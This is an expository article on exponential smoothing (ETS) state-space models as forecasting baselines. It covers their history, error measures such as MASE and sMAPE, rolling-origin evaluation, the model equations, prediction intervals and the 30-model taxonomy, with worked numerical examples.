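# Exponential smoothing state-space models (ETS) as a baseline for time series forecasting

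## What exponential smoothing and forecasting baselines are

Exponential smoothing forecasts a series of numbers from its past values, giving more weight to recent ones. Its first users, in the 1940s and 1950s, included the US Navy and American manufacturers, who used it to track submarines and plan inventory. Its modern form is a family of statistical models called ETS, for error, trend and seasonality, the three components that distinguish the models from one another. An ETS model describes a series by its current level and, if needed, a trend and a seasonal pattern, and it corrects each of these by a fraction of the latest forecast error. Software fits a separate model to each series. Researchers often use ETS as a baseline, meaning that they compare new forecasting methods against it.

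A time series is a sequence of observations of one quantity at regular intervals, such as the monthly sales of a saucepan. The forecast origin is the last observation the forecaster has when making the forecast, and the horizon is how many periods ahead the forecast reaches. Forecasters call the data up to the origin in-sample and the data after it out-of-sample.

### Simple exponential smoothing

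The smallest member of the family, simple exponential smoothing (SES), is meant for a series with no trend and no seasonal pattern. It keeps a single number, the level, which is an estimate of where the series currently stands. When a new observation arrives, the new level is a weighted average of that observation and the old level:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

Here $y_t$ is the observation in period $t$, $\ell_t$ is the level after that observation, and the smoothing parameter alpha is a number between 0 and 1. The forecast for every future period is the latest level, so the forecasts form a flat line on a chart.

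The same rule has a second form:

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha\,(y_t - \ell_{t-1})$$

The old level was the forecast of $y_t$, so the term in brackets is the forecast error, and the new forecast is the old one plus a fraction $\alpha$ of that error. Gardner (2005), in the review *Exponential smoothing*, calls the two equations the recurrence form and the error-correction form. The inventors used the recurrence form, but the error-correction form is simpler and gives the same forecasts, and the ETS models in the next section are based on it.

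In this example, the level starts at 100, alpha is 0.3, and the next three observations are 110, 104 and 98.

| Period | Forecast (old level) | Observation | Error | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 10 | 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 103 |
| 2 | 103 | 104 | 1 | 103 + 0.3 × 1 = 103.3 |
| 3 | 103.3 | 98 | −5.3 | 103.3 − 0.3 × 5.3 = 101.71 |

The forecast for period 4 is 101.71, and so is the forecast for period 15.

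The word "exponential" refers to the weights. Substituting each level into the next gives 101.71 = 0.3 × 98 + 0.21 × 104 + 0.147 × 110 + 0.343 × 100. Each observation has 0.7 times the weight of the one after it, and the starting level has the remaining weight, which falls below 3% after ten observations. With alpha at 0.1 it would still be about 35%, so the starting value matters a good deal when the series is short and alpha is small.

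Alpha therefore sets how quickly the weights shrink for older observations. When alpha is 1, the forecast is the last observation, and when it is near 0, the weights are almost equal. *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) places SES between the last observation and the average of the whole history. A high alpha suits a series whose mean moves quickly, but it also lets more random variation into the forecast.

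### From submarines to saucepans

Robert G. Brown, an operations research analyst for the US Navy, devised exponential smoothing during the Second World War. According to Gardner, the Navy assigned him in 1944 to model the location of submarines. His model was essentially SES for continuous data. A mechanical computer called a ball-disk integrator used the location data to estimate a submarine's velocity and how far ahead of it a destroyer should fire its depth charges. In the early 1950s Brown adapted the idea to data that arrive period by period and used it to forecast demand for spare parts. SES requires one stored number for each part, while a twelve-month moving average requires twelve. This saving led the Navy to adopt smoothing throughout its inventory systems.

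Charles Holt, working independently of Brown and with support from the Office of Naval Research, extended exponential smoothing to series with trends and seasonal patterns in a 1957 memorandum. The memorandum was not published until 2004. The method became widely known through Holt's student Peter Winters, which is why it is still called the Holt-Winters method.

Winters (1960), in *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages*, considered firms that needed monthly or weekly forecasts for tens of thousands of products, so the forecasts had to be quick to compute and take little storage. He tried the method on three series: monthly sales of a cooking utensil, two-monthly sales of one colour and can size of paint, and the number of cellars a builder of prefabricated houses excavated each month. He used the first two or three years of each series to set the starting values. He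 then went through the remaining years one period at a time, making a forecast as if the future were unknown, comparing it with actual sales, and updating the model with the actual figure.

He compared the full method, with level, trend and season, against two simpler rules. One averaged the last two periods, and the other averaged the last year and multiplied the result by a seasonal factor. The figures below are standard deviations of the one-period forecast errors, in the units of each series.

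| Method | Cooking utensil | Paint | Cellars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, best weights for each series | 479 | 83.5 | 19.0 |
| Smoothing, one set of weights for all three | 494 | 85.5 | 22.2 |
| Last year's average × seasonal factor | 512 | 97.5 | 22.6 |
| Average of last two periods | 733 | 177.9 | 28.6 |

Smoothing was the most accurate method on all three series, but Winters chose its weights by trying many combinations on the same months he used for the comparison. The rival rules were not tuned this way. On cellars, the gap between smoothing with a shared set of weights and the seasonal average, 22.2 against 22.6, is small enough that the tuning could explain it. Tuning is a much less likely explanation for the paint result. Winters also concluded that smoothing responds faster to sudden shifts in a series, but his table reports only overall errors and does not test this separately.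 Still, the test had most of what a modern comparison needs: real data, forecasts scored against later months, and simple rules as benchmarks.

### What a baseline is for

A forecast's error is hard to judge by itself. An error of 5% would be excellent for a share price next year but poor for a country's population. A baseline is a simple method whose error on the same data provides a comparison, and a new method that cannot beat it does not justify its added complexity.

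The simplest baseline is the naive forecast, which sets every future value equal to the last observation, 98 in the example above. It is the same as SES with alpha set to 1. No method can do better on a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise. Exchange rates and share prices are close to random walks.

For seasonal data, the counterpart is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same season one cycle earlier, so next January's forecast is last January's figure. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasts, explains that this forecast, too, is optimal in one case, when each observation equals the one a full cycle before it plus random noise.

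Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) found, in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, that machine learning papers had gone wrong by leaving out these simple rules. Their main example is Autoformer, a neural network for long-range forecasting, whose developers tested it on daily exchange rates up to 720 days ahead without comparing it to a naive forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues added one. Its mean squared error was 0.078 at 96 days, against the 0.197 reported for Autoformer, and 0.817 at 720 days, against 1.447. The naive forecast was more accurate at all four horizons, while the network needed hours of computing on an ordinary processor. The developers of a later network, FiLM, reported an error of 0.727 at 720 days, which is better than the naive forecast's, but Hewamalage and colleagues ran the published code five times and got errors between 1.100 and 1.491.

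A baseline also has to suit the data. The paper on another network, Informer, won an award at a leading AI conference. It compared Informer on hourly electricity data with ARIMA, a classical model that predicts a series from its own past values and past errors, but it used a version of ARIMA with no seasonal terms, even though the series had obvious daily cycles. When Hewamalage and colleagues included those cycles in the ARIMA model, its mean squared error on one of these datasets was 0.140, against 0.257 for the better of two versions of Informer. ETS is a candidate baseline partly because it can model both a trend and a season, which the naive rules cannot.

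### Measuring the error

Averaging raw errors over many series does not work, because a series in millions swamps a series in tens. Percentage errors remove the units but fail when an observation is zero or close to it. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, took three unremarkable series, among them the monthly returns of Disney shares and the sales of a lubricant, and showed that the measures then in use gave infinite or undefined values on them. Their own proposal, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), did not. It divides the average size of the forecast errors by the average size of the errors that a naive forecast would have made within the history:

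$$\text{MASE} = \frac{A}{Q}, \qquad A = \frac{|y_{T+1} - \hat{y}_{T+1}| + \dots + |y_{T+H} - \hat{y}_{T+H}|}{H}, \qquad Q = \frac{|y_{m+1} - y_1| + \dots + |y_T - y_{T-m}|}{T-m}$$

$T$ is the forecast origin, $H$ is the horizon and $\hat{y}$ is the forecast. The seasonal cycle has length $m$, which is 12 for monthly data and 1 for data without a season. The denominator $Q$ is therefore the average error of the seasonal naive forecast.

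In the example, the history 110, 104, 98 changes by 6 each period, so the MASE denominator is 6. Suppose the next two values are 100 and 104. The SES forecast of 101.71 misses by 1.71 and 2.29, an average of 2, so its MASE is 0.33. The naive forecast of 98 misses by 2 and 6, an average of 4, so its MASE is 0.67.

A method with a MASE above 1 is often no worse than the naive method, because the denominator measures errors one step (or one season) ahead within the history, while the numerator may cover a long horizon, where every method does worse. The denominator can also be unreliable when the history is short. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, repeatedly simulated a seasonal monthly process and found that the denominator typically varied between simulated series by about a third of its mean with 24 months of history, and by 9% with 200 months.

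Two other measures come from the M4 competition of 2018, in which teams forecast 100,000 series. The first is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{|y_{T+h} - \hat{y}_{T+h}|}{(|y_{T+h}| + |\hat{y}_{T+h}|)/2}$$

Despite its name, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) favours forecasts that are too high, as Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) show in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 110 gives an error of 9.5% and a forecast of 90 gives an error of 10.5%. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) still describes sMAPE as treating errors in both directions equally. sMAPE also still has trouble with values near zero, although the M4 organisers kept such series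 out of their data.

The second M4 measure, the overall weighted average (OWA), combines sMAPE and MASE. It divides a method's average sMAPE over all series by that of the Naive2 benchmark, does the same with MASE, and averages the two ratios. Naive2 is the naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment. If a statistical test finds a seasonal pattern, the procedure divides it out, carries the last adjusted value forward, and multiplies the pattern back in. Naive2 has an OWA of 1 by definition, and lower is better. *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) reports a method with a MASE of 1.63 and an sMAPE of 12.65%, compared with 1.91 and 13.56% for Naive2. The ratios are 0.85 and 0.93, which average to an OWA of 0.89. The method is therefore about 11% more accurate than Naive2 by this measure, although its MASE is well above 1.

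A method's OWA over all of M4 mostly reflects its performance on yearly, quarterly and monthly data, which make up 95% of the series. A method could do badly on the 414 hourly series and barely drop in the ranking.

All these measures score a single forecast value per period. Someone deciding how much stock to hold also needs to know how far off the forecast might be. Many methods therefore forecast a distribution of possible values. The usual score for a distribution is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Lower is better, and the score rises when the distribution is centred far from the actual value or is needlessly wide. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, CRPS equals the absolute error.

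Researchers often approximate CRPS through quantiles, the values below which the outcome should fall with a given probability. Ebrahim and colleagues use nine of them, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and score each by its pinball loss. If the forecast 90th percentile is 110 and the outcome is 120, the loss is 0.9 times the gap of 10, which is 9. If the outcome is 100, the loss is 0.1 times 10, which is 1. Setting the 90th percentile too low therefore leads to large losses over time, while setting it too high adds a small loss in almost every period. Doubling the average pinball loss over many evenly spaced quantiles gives a close approximation of CRPS.

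### Moving the origin

The simplest way to test a forecasting method is to hide the end of a series, forecast it once and compute the error. This is called fixed-origin evaluation, and the M4 competition used it. Its weakness is that the result depends on one stretch of time. Castle and colleagues forecast the yearly series of M4 and its predecessor M3 one step ahead from twelve successive origins, and found that the ranking of methods could change from one origin to another.

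In rolling-origin evaluation, the forecaster makes a forecast, moves the origin forward, adds the newly revealed observations to the history, refits the model if desired, and forecasts again over the same horizon. With 60 months of data, a horizon of 12 and a first origin at month 36, there are 13 possible origins and 156 forecast errors, compared with 12 errors from a fixed origin. Because the forecast windows overlap, the 156 errors provide much less evidence than 156 independent errors would. Winters used essentially this method in 1960, with a horizon of one.

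Scores from fixed-origin and rolling-origin evaluation are not directly comparable. On one monthly series, Hewamalage and colleagues measured a root mean squared error of 37.10 for the naive forecast with a fixed origin and 31.23 with a rolling origin, because the rolling version uses a newer last observation each time the origin moves. They also warn about leakage, in which information from the test period enters the forecast, for example when a researcher smooths or rescales the entire series before splitting it into history and test period.

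### Two meanings of "robust"

Forecasters praise methods as robust in two senses that have little to do with each other.

A method is robust across series if it is seldom much worse than the best available method for each one. Ebrahim and colleagues measured this on nine simulated processes at four lengths by dividing a method's error on each kind of series by the best method's error there and taking the largest ratio. That ratio was 1.31 for TimesFM-3, a large pretrained neural network that Google released in August 2026, and at least 2.2 for every classical method in the study, including AutoETS (software that tries many ETS models and keeps the one with the best score). The largest of the classical methods' ratios came on series with only two seasonal cycles of history. A good average over thousands of series can hide such failures, so claims that ETS is robust in this sense depend on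 which series were compared.

A method is outlier-robust if a few extreme observations have little effect on it. Standard exponential smoothing is not outlier-robust because it adjusts the level by a fixed share of the forecast error, however large that error is. Suppose the level is 100, alpha is 0.3, and a clerk types 200 instead of 100. The level jumps to 130, and if every later observation is 100, the forecasts are 130, 121, 114.7 and 110.3. The median of the last five observations would have stayed at 100.

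But if sales really have doubled, the level reaches 151 after two months at 200, while the median is still 100. A forecaster who has seen only the first 200 cannot know whether it is a mistake or sales have doubled.

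## The ETS models and their equations

The error-correction form of simple exponential smoothing is a rule for updating a forecast. It does not describe how the data arise, so a forecaster cannot work out from it how far off the forecast is likely to be. One added assumption turns the rule into a statistical model: the errors are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The model has two equations:

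$$y_t = \ell_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha\,\varepsilon_t$$

The first equation, the measurement equation, splits each observation into a predictable part, the previous level, and an unpredictable part, the innovation $\varepsilon_t$. The second, the state equation, moves the level by a fraction of the same innovation. The level is called a "state" because nobody observes it directly, hence the name state-space model. OTexts' *8.5 Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, a section of an online textbook, uses "method" for an algorithm that produces point forecasts and "model" for a random process that could have generated the data. A model gives the same point forecasts as its method, plus a distribution of future values.

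This model is ETS(A,N,N). The letters stand for the types of error, trend and seasonality, in that order, so the model has additive error, no trend and no seasonality. The other ETS models use different combinations of these types.

### Trend

Holt's method adds a second state, the trend $b_t$, which is the amount by which the level grows each period. With a plain additive trend the forecasts climb by the same amount for ever. Gardner and McKenzie proposed a damped version in 1985, in which the trend shrinks by a factor $\phi$ every period. Without a season, the damped model is ETS(A,Ad,N), where $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast of $y_t$ made one period earlier:

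$$\begin{aligned} \hat{y}_t &= \ell_{t-1} + \phi b_{t-1} \\ y_t &= \hat{y}_t + \varepsilon_t \\ \ell_t &= \hat{y}_t + \alpha\,\varepsilon_t \\ b_t &= \phi b_{t-1} + \beta\,\varepsilon_t \end{aligned}$$

Setting $\phi$ to 1 gives the undamped model, ETS(A,A,N). Setting it to 0 removes the trend and leaves simple exponential smoothing.

Suppose the level is 100, the trend is 2, $\phi$ is 0.9, $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.05. The forecast is 100 + 0.9 × 2 = 101.8. The observation is 105, so the innovation is 3.2. The new level is 101.8 + 0.3 × 3.2 = 102.76, and the new trend is 0.9 × 2 + 0.05 × 3.2 = 1.96. The next forecast is 102.76 + 0.9 × 1.96 = 104.52.

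To forecast further ahead, the forecaster repeats these equations with every future innovation set to zero. The forecast for $h$ periods ahead is then

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,b_t$$

The sum in brackets approaches $\phi/(1-\phi)$, which is 9 here, so the forecasts level off at 102.76 + 9 × 1.96 = 120.4. The table compares them with undamped forecasts that start from the same level and trend.

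| Periods ahead | Damped trend | Undamped trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104.52 | 104.72 |
| 2 | 106.11 | 106.68 |
| 12 | 115.42 | 126.28 |
| 24 | 118.99 | 149.80 |
| 60 | 120.37 | 220.36 |

The forecast levels off later when the damping factor is closer to 1. With $\phi$ at 0.98, the forecast 12 periods ahead includes about 10.5 times the current trend, compared with 12 times for a straight line.

Published versions of the damped trend differ in when the damping starts. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2002), which set out most of the ETS family, left the first period ahead undamped. Gardner saw no statistical reason for this, given the success of the original version. In the example, the 2002 version would forecast 104.85 for the next period and level off at 122.4. *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*,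 the 2008 book by Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, damps from the first period, as the equations above do.

The trend parameter also has two conventions. Many older texts update the trend as a weighted average with a parameter $\beta^*$, while the $\beta$ in the ETS equations equals $\alpha\beta^*$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, for example, $\beta = 0.05$ corresponds to $\beta^* \approx 0.167$, so anyone copying parameters between programs has to check which one each program reports.

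### Season

A seasonal model keeps one more number for each season of the cycle, twelve for monthly data. With an additive season, the number is an amount that the season adds to or subtracts from the level. ETS(A,A,A), the additive Holt-Winters model, has a level, an undamped trend and an additive season with a cycle of $m$ periods:

$$\begin{aligned} y_t &= \ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + s_{t-m} + \varepsilon_t \\ \ell_t &= \ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + \alpha\,\varepsilon_t \\ s_t &= s_{t-m} + \gamma\,\varepsilon_t \\ b_t &= b_{t-1} + \beta\,\varepsilon_t \end{aligned}$$

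If the level is 100 and the trend is 2 in November, the December effect is 30, and alpha, beta and gamma are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.1, the forecast for December is 132. If the actual value is 140, the innovation is 8, so the level becomes 104.4, the trend becomes 2.4 and the December effect becomes 30.8. The other eleven seasonal effects do not change until their own months. The forecast for the following December is 104.4 + 12 × 2.4 + 30.8 = 164.

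A multiplicative seasonal component is a factor that multiplies the forecast. A December factor of 1.3 raises the forecast by 30%, which is 30 units when the level is 100 and 60 units when it is 200. This form suits series whose seasonal swings grow with their level, as those in sales and passenger numbers often do.

Software normally starts the additive seasonal effects so that they sum to zero, but the sum drifts because each update changes only one season. In the example, the effects sum to 0.8 after one update, so part of what belongs in the level is now in the seasonal effects. Gardner cites work by Lawton showing that, in the additive case, the errors in the level and the seasonal effects cancel in the forecasts. They still matter to someone who wants to read the level as a seasonally adjusted figure. Archibald and Koehler checked 401 monthly series and found 12 in which the additive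 method's level, trend or seasonal effects were off by more than 5%. Gardner considered it unknown whether a forecaster could safely ignore the drift when the seasonal effects are multiplicative.

### Additive and multiplicative errors

The first letter in the name describes how the size of the errors behaves. With an additive error, the typical miss is the same number of units whatever the level. With a multiplicative error, it is the same percentage of the forecast. The smallest model of the second kind is ETS(M,N,N):

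$$y_t = \ell_{t-1}(1 + \varepsilon_t), \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1}(1 + \alpha\,\varepsilon_t)$$

The innovation is now a relative error, $\varepsilon_t = (y_t - \ell_{t-1})/\ell_{t-1}$. Substituting this into the second equation gives $\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha(y_t - \ell_{t-1})$, which is the update of ETS(A,N,N). With the same $\alpha$ and starting level, the two models therefore have the same level after every observation and give the same point forecasts.

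The additive and multiplicative models give different prediction intervals because the spread is fixed in the additive model and proportional to the forecast in the multiplicative model. The table gives 95% intervals for the next observation when $\sigma$ is 5 units in the additive model and 5% in the multiplicative model.

| Current level and forecast | Additive error | Multiplicative error |
|---|---|---|
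| 20 | 10.2 to 29.8 | 18.0 to 22.0 |
| 100 | 90.2 to 109.8 | 90.2 to 109.8 |
| 200 | 190.2 to 209.8 | 180.4 to 219.6 |

In models with a trend or seasonal component as well as a level, the spread of a multiplicative error changes with all of these components, so a monthly seasonal series has wider prediction intervals in its busy months than in its quiet ones.

In practice the point forecasts seldom match exactly because, as Gardner points out, the two versions agree only if fitting gives both the same parameters, which he thought improbable. Software usually fits the additive version by minimising squared errors and the multiplicative version by minimising squared relative errors. On a growing series, the multiplicative version therefore gives more weight to the early years, when a miss of 5 units was a larger percentage.

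### One error for every state

All these models are cases of one general form. Let $x_t$ be the list of states, for example level, trend and seasonal effects. Then

$$y_t = w(x_{t-1}) + r(x_{t-1})\,\varepsilon_t, \qquad x_t = f(x_{t-1}) + g(x_{t-1})\,\varepsilon_t$$

The function $w$ gives the one-step forecast, and $f$ carries the states forward by one period. The function $r$ sets the scale of the error: it is 1 for additive errors and equals the forecast for multiplicative errors. The function $g$ sets how much of the innovation goes into each state. When every component is additive, $w$ and $f$ reduce to multiplication by fixed numbers and $g$ is a fixed list. For the damped trend,

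$$y_t = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \phi \end{pmatrix} x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad x_t = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \phi \\ 0 & \phi \end{pmatrix} x_{t-1} + \begin{pmatrix} \alpha \\ \beta \end{pmatrix} \varepsilon_t$$

The same $\varepsilon_t$ appears in every equation, which makes ETS an innovations, or single-source-of-error, model. In most other state-space models, each state has its own random shock. Snyder (1988) gave the smoothing methods this single-error foundation in *Statistical Foundations of Exponential Smoothing*.

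Each period, a forecaster can compare one new observation with one forecast. In the damped-trend example, the observation was 3.2 above the forecast. The data don't show separately how far the level and the trend moved, so the smoothing equations revise the level by alpha times 3.2 and the trend by beta times 3.2. The single-error model treats these revisions as the true movements of the states.

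The older approach keeps the shocks apart. Snyder, Koehler and Ord (1998), in *Lead Time Demand for Simple Exponential Smoothing*, set it beside the single-error version. The economist John Muth had studied both in 1960 as possible foundations for SES. In his two-error model,

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + v_t$$

where $e_t$ is noise in the observation, $v_t$ is a shock to the level, and the two are independent. The best forecast is again simple exponential smoothing once the series is long enough, and the two variances determine alpha. If $v_t$ is small compared with $e_t$, most of each surprise is noise and alpha is low. An alpha of 0.3 corresponds to level shocks with about 13% of the variance of the noise.

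One advantage of the single-error model is that it allows a wider range of series than the two-error model. If alpha is above 1, a rise in one period can make a further rise in the next more likely. This can't happen in the two-error model, because noise tends to reverse itself. For example, with a level of 100, an alpha of 1.2 and an observation of 110, the single-error model forecasts 112, which makes sense for a series whose changes tend to continue. Most software keeps alpha below 1, however, so this advantage is largely theoretical.

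A second advantage of the single-error model is that its estimated states converge to their true values as data accumulate, as Ord, Snyder and colleagues (2005) showed in *Time Series Forecasting*. For SES, this happens because the starting level gets less weight with each observation, so an error in it matters less. In the two-error model, some uncertainty about the level always remains because the forecaster can't tell how much of the latest forecast error was noise.

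The third advantage did the most to make ETS a complete family. According to Gardner, researchers had been unable to find a multiple-error model that matches Holt-Winters smoothing with multiplicative seasonality. Ord, Koehler and Snyder (1995), in *Estimation and Prediction for a Class of Dynamic Nonlinear Statistical Models*, solved the problem with non-linear models that have a single primary source of randomness. The non-linear equations cause little trouble, because the innovation can be calculated directly from each new observation and then used to update the states. The software can also compute the likelihood of the data under each model in a single pass, which the fitting procedure in the next section relies on.

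### Prediction intervals

For ETS(A,N,N) the spread of a forecast follows from the equations in a few steps. Each future level is the previous one plus $\alpha$ times an innovation, so the observation $h$ periods ahead is

$$y_{t+h} = \ell_t + \alpha(\varepsilon_{t+1} + \dots + \varepsilon_{t+h-1}) + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

The innovations are independent, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(y_{t+h}) = \sigma^2\left[1 + (h-1)\,\alpha^2\right]$$

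The first term is the noise in the future observation, and every period in between adds $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ because the level may drift. A 95% interval is the point forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. The interval barely widens with the horizon when $\alpha$ is near 0, but when $\alpha$ is 1 the series is a random walk and the variance grows in proportion to $h$.

Trends add more uncertainty because an error in the trend builds up with every period. *7.7 Forecasting with ETS models*, in an earlier edition of the textbook, lists the formulas for all six additive models. The next table shows the standard deviation of the forecast error for three of them, with $\sigma = 5$ and the smoothing parameters from the damped-trend example.

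| Periods ahead | ETS(A,N,N) | ETS(A,Ad,N) | ETS(A,A,N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| 12 | 7.1 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| 24 | 8.8 | 15.2 | 23.5 |

Two years ahead on monthly data, the undamped trend model's forecast distribution is more than two and a half times as wide as the level-only model's, with a beta of only 0.05.

Inventory planners need the spread of total demand over the lead time, the wait between ordering goods and receiving them. Robert Brown's original rule multiplied the one-period standard deviation by $\sqrt{h}$, and many stock-control programs adopted it. Snyder and colleagues showed that this is right only if alpha is 0, when the level never moves. A surprise that raises the level raises demand in every remaining week of the lead time, so the weekly errors pile up instead of partly cancelling. Their formula replaces $\sqrt{h}$ with

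$$\sqrt{h + \alpha h(h-1)\left[1 + \alpha(2h-1)/6\right]}$$

With a lead time of nine weeks and an alpha of 0.3, the multiplier is 7 instead of 3. If $\sigma$ is 5 and the planner accepts a 5% risk of running out, the old rule gives a safety stock of about 25 units and the corrected rule gives about 58.

Koehler, Hyndman and colleagues (2005), in *Prediction intervals for exponential smoothing using two new classes of state space*, derived exact variance formulas for 15 of the models. For the others, software simulates possible futures. For each one, it starts from the latest states, draws a random innovation, uses the equations to compute an observation and new states, and repeats this up to the horizon. After several thousand runs (5,000 by default in the R package forecast), the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated values in each period mark a 95% interval. Simulation works for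 every model in the family and for totals over a lead time, and it can draw from the model's past errors when these do not look normal.

The simulated futures also show that a point forecast need not be the average outcome. *7.7 Forecasting with ETS models* describes the point forecasts as medians and notes that they differ from the means when errors are multiplicative. For ETS(M,N,N), however, the point forecast is the mean. Each factor $1 + \alpha\varepsilon$ averages 1, so the mean stays at the latest level, while the median is slightly below it from the second period ahead. The gap is tiny when errors are a few percent and can matter when they are large.

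Prediction intervals from formulas or simulations usually treat the fitted parameters, the starting states and $\sigma$ as exactly known. Simulated intervals were too narrow on the series from the M1 and M3 forecasting competitions, and Gardner expected the formula-based intervals to be too narrow as well because they also assume normal errors.

### Is it a model at all?

In 2000 Johnston responded to the published version of the lead-time paper, objecting to the whole single-error approach. By Gardner's account, Johnston's main argument was that the single-error form of SES is only an estimation procedure. This view is understandable because the level in ETS(A,N,N) is the forecast itself, and the state equation is the smoothing formula with a probability distribution attached. In Muth's two-error model, by contrast, the level is a real quantity, such as underlying demand, that changes independently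 of the random variation in sales around it.

Snyder and colleagues replied that both versions are special cases of a more general state-space model, which has one error in the observation and another in the level and allows any correlation between them. It reduces to Muth's model when the correlation is zero and to the single-error model when the correlation is perfect. This answers the charge as worded, because a single-error model defines a random process from which anyone can simulate data. But it does not show that the process plausibly describes how a shop's sales arise, since a typing error in the records should not change underlying demand.

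For simple smoothing with alpha between 0 and 1, the single-error and two-error models give the same point forecasts. They also give the same variance formula and intervals, because the level shocks in the two-error model have variance $\alpha^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the one-step forecast error. The models differ in whether past observations determine the level exactly. If the level was 100, alpha is 0.3 and the observation was 110, the level is now exactly 103 in the single-error model, while in the two-error model 103 is an estimate with a margin of error.

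That difference matters more for measuring a trend than for forecasting. The comparison in *Single and multiple error state-space models for signal extraction* favours the single-error form for computing the likelihood (how probable the data are under the model) and for seasonal adjustment, and the multiple-error form for extracting a trend. As a forecasting baseline, ETS needs only the single-error form.

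### Thirty models

Pegels proposed the first classification of smoothing methods by trend and season in 1969. Gardner added the damped additive trend in 1985, and Taylor added a damped multiplicative trend in 2003. A multiplicative trend is a growth rate. From a level of 100, an additive trend of 5 units per period reaches 220 after 24 periods, while a growth rate of 5% per period reaches 323.

This makes five kinds of trend (none, additive, damped additive, multiplicative and damped multiplicative) and three kinds of season (none, additive and multiplicative). The 15 combinations each come with two kinds of error, which gives 30 models. Not all of them are safe to compute. The equations of ETS(A,N,M) show the problem:

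$$y_t = \ell_{t-1}s_{t-m} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha\,\varepsilon_t / s_{t-m}, \qquad s_t = s_{t-m} + \gamma\,\varepsilon_t / \ell_{t-1}$$

In ETS(A,N,M), the level update divides the error by the seasonal factor, and the seasonal update divides it by the level. Suppose an ice cream maker's January factor is 0.02 and alpha is 0.3. If January sales are 5 units above the forecast, the level for the whole year rises by 0.3 × 5 / 0.02 = 75 units. In the version with multiplicative errors, ETS(M,N,M), the updates are $\ell_{t-1}(1+\alpha\varepsilon_t)$ and $s_{t-m}(1+\gamma\varepsilon_t)$, which don't divide by the level or the seasonal factor alone.

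In *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, Hyndman and Khandakar (2008) advise caution with every combination that involves such a division. These models have either an additive error with a multiplicative trend or season, or a multiplicative error with a multiplicative trend and an additive season. The table shows which error types remain for each combination of trend and season.

| Trend | No season | Additive season | Multiplicative season |
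|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, M | A, M | M |
| Additive | A, M | A, M | M |
| Damped additive | A, M | A, M | M |
| Multiplicative | M | none | M |
| Damped multiplicative | M | none | M |

Of the 30 models, 19 remain. Many programs also leave out the multiplicative trends, which leaves the 15 models in the first three rows. *Smooth forecasting with the smooth package in R* (Svetunkov, 2023) counts the same number in ets(), the best-known ETS function in R. Svetunkov's own function, es(), offers all 30. OTexts' *7.4 A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods* omits multiplicative trends because they tend to forecast poorly, and the documentation of another of Svetunkov's functions, *Augmented Dynamic Adaptive Model*, describes them as less stable. The damped multiplicative trend has a better record than this suggests. In Gardner's figures for 1,428 monthly series from the M3 competition,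 Taylor's damped multiplicative trend has a symmetric percentage error of 14.4%, compared with 14.6% for the damped additive trend, a difference too small to settle which is better.

Data with zeros or negative values narrow the choice further, to the six models in which every component is additive: ETS(A,N,N), ETS(A,A,N), ETS(A,Ad,N) and the same three with an additive season. Multiplicative components use ratios, and a ratio to a zero or negative quantity is undefined or meaningless. For example, if ETS(M,N,N) with an alpha of 0.3 is applied to a product that has stopped selling, ten months of zeros bring the level down from 100 to 2.8, and a single sale of 10 units then counts as an error of about 250%. Longer runs of zeros bring the level, which is the divisor, arbitrarily close to zero. The additive models don't divide by the level, but they can produce negative forecasts for quantities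 that cannot be negative.

### One season and no outside variables

The standard ETS model allows only one seasonal cycle. Half-hourly electricity demand has at least two, a daily cycle of 48 periods and a weekly cycle of 336. A cycle of 336 covers both, but the model then has 336 seasonal effects to estimate and updates each only once a week. With a cycle of 48, the model does not distinguish between days of the week.

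Models with long seasonal cycles are also slow to compute. In the conventional layout, the state list holds all the seasonal effects, and the software shifts them by one place every period. Svetunkov notes that the matrix multiplications become slow when the cycle is longer than about 24 periods. For a weekly cycle in half-hourly data, the matrix is 338 × 338. His smooth package looks up the effect from one cycle earlier instead of shifting the whole list. This leaves the equations and forecasts unchanged, but an ETS(A,A,A) model then needs only a 3 × 3 matrix, whatever the length of the cycle.

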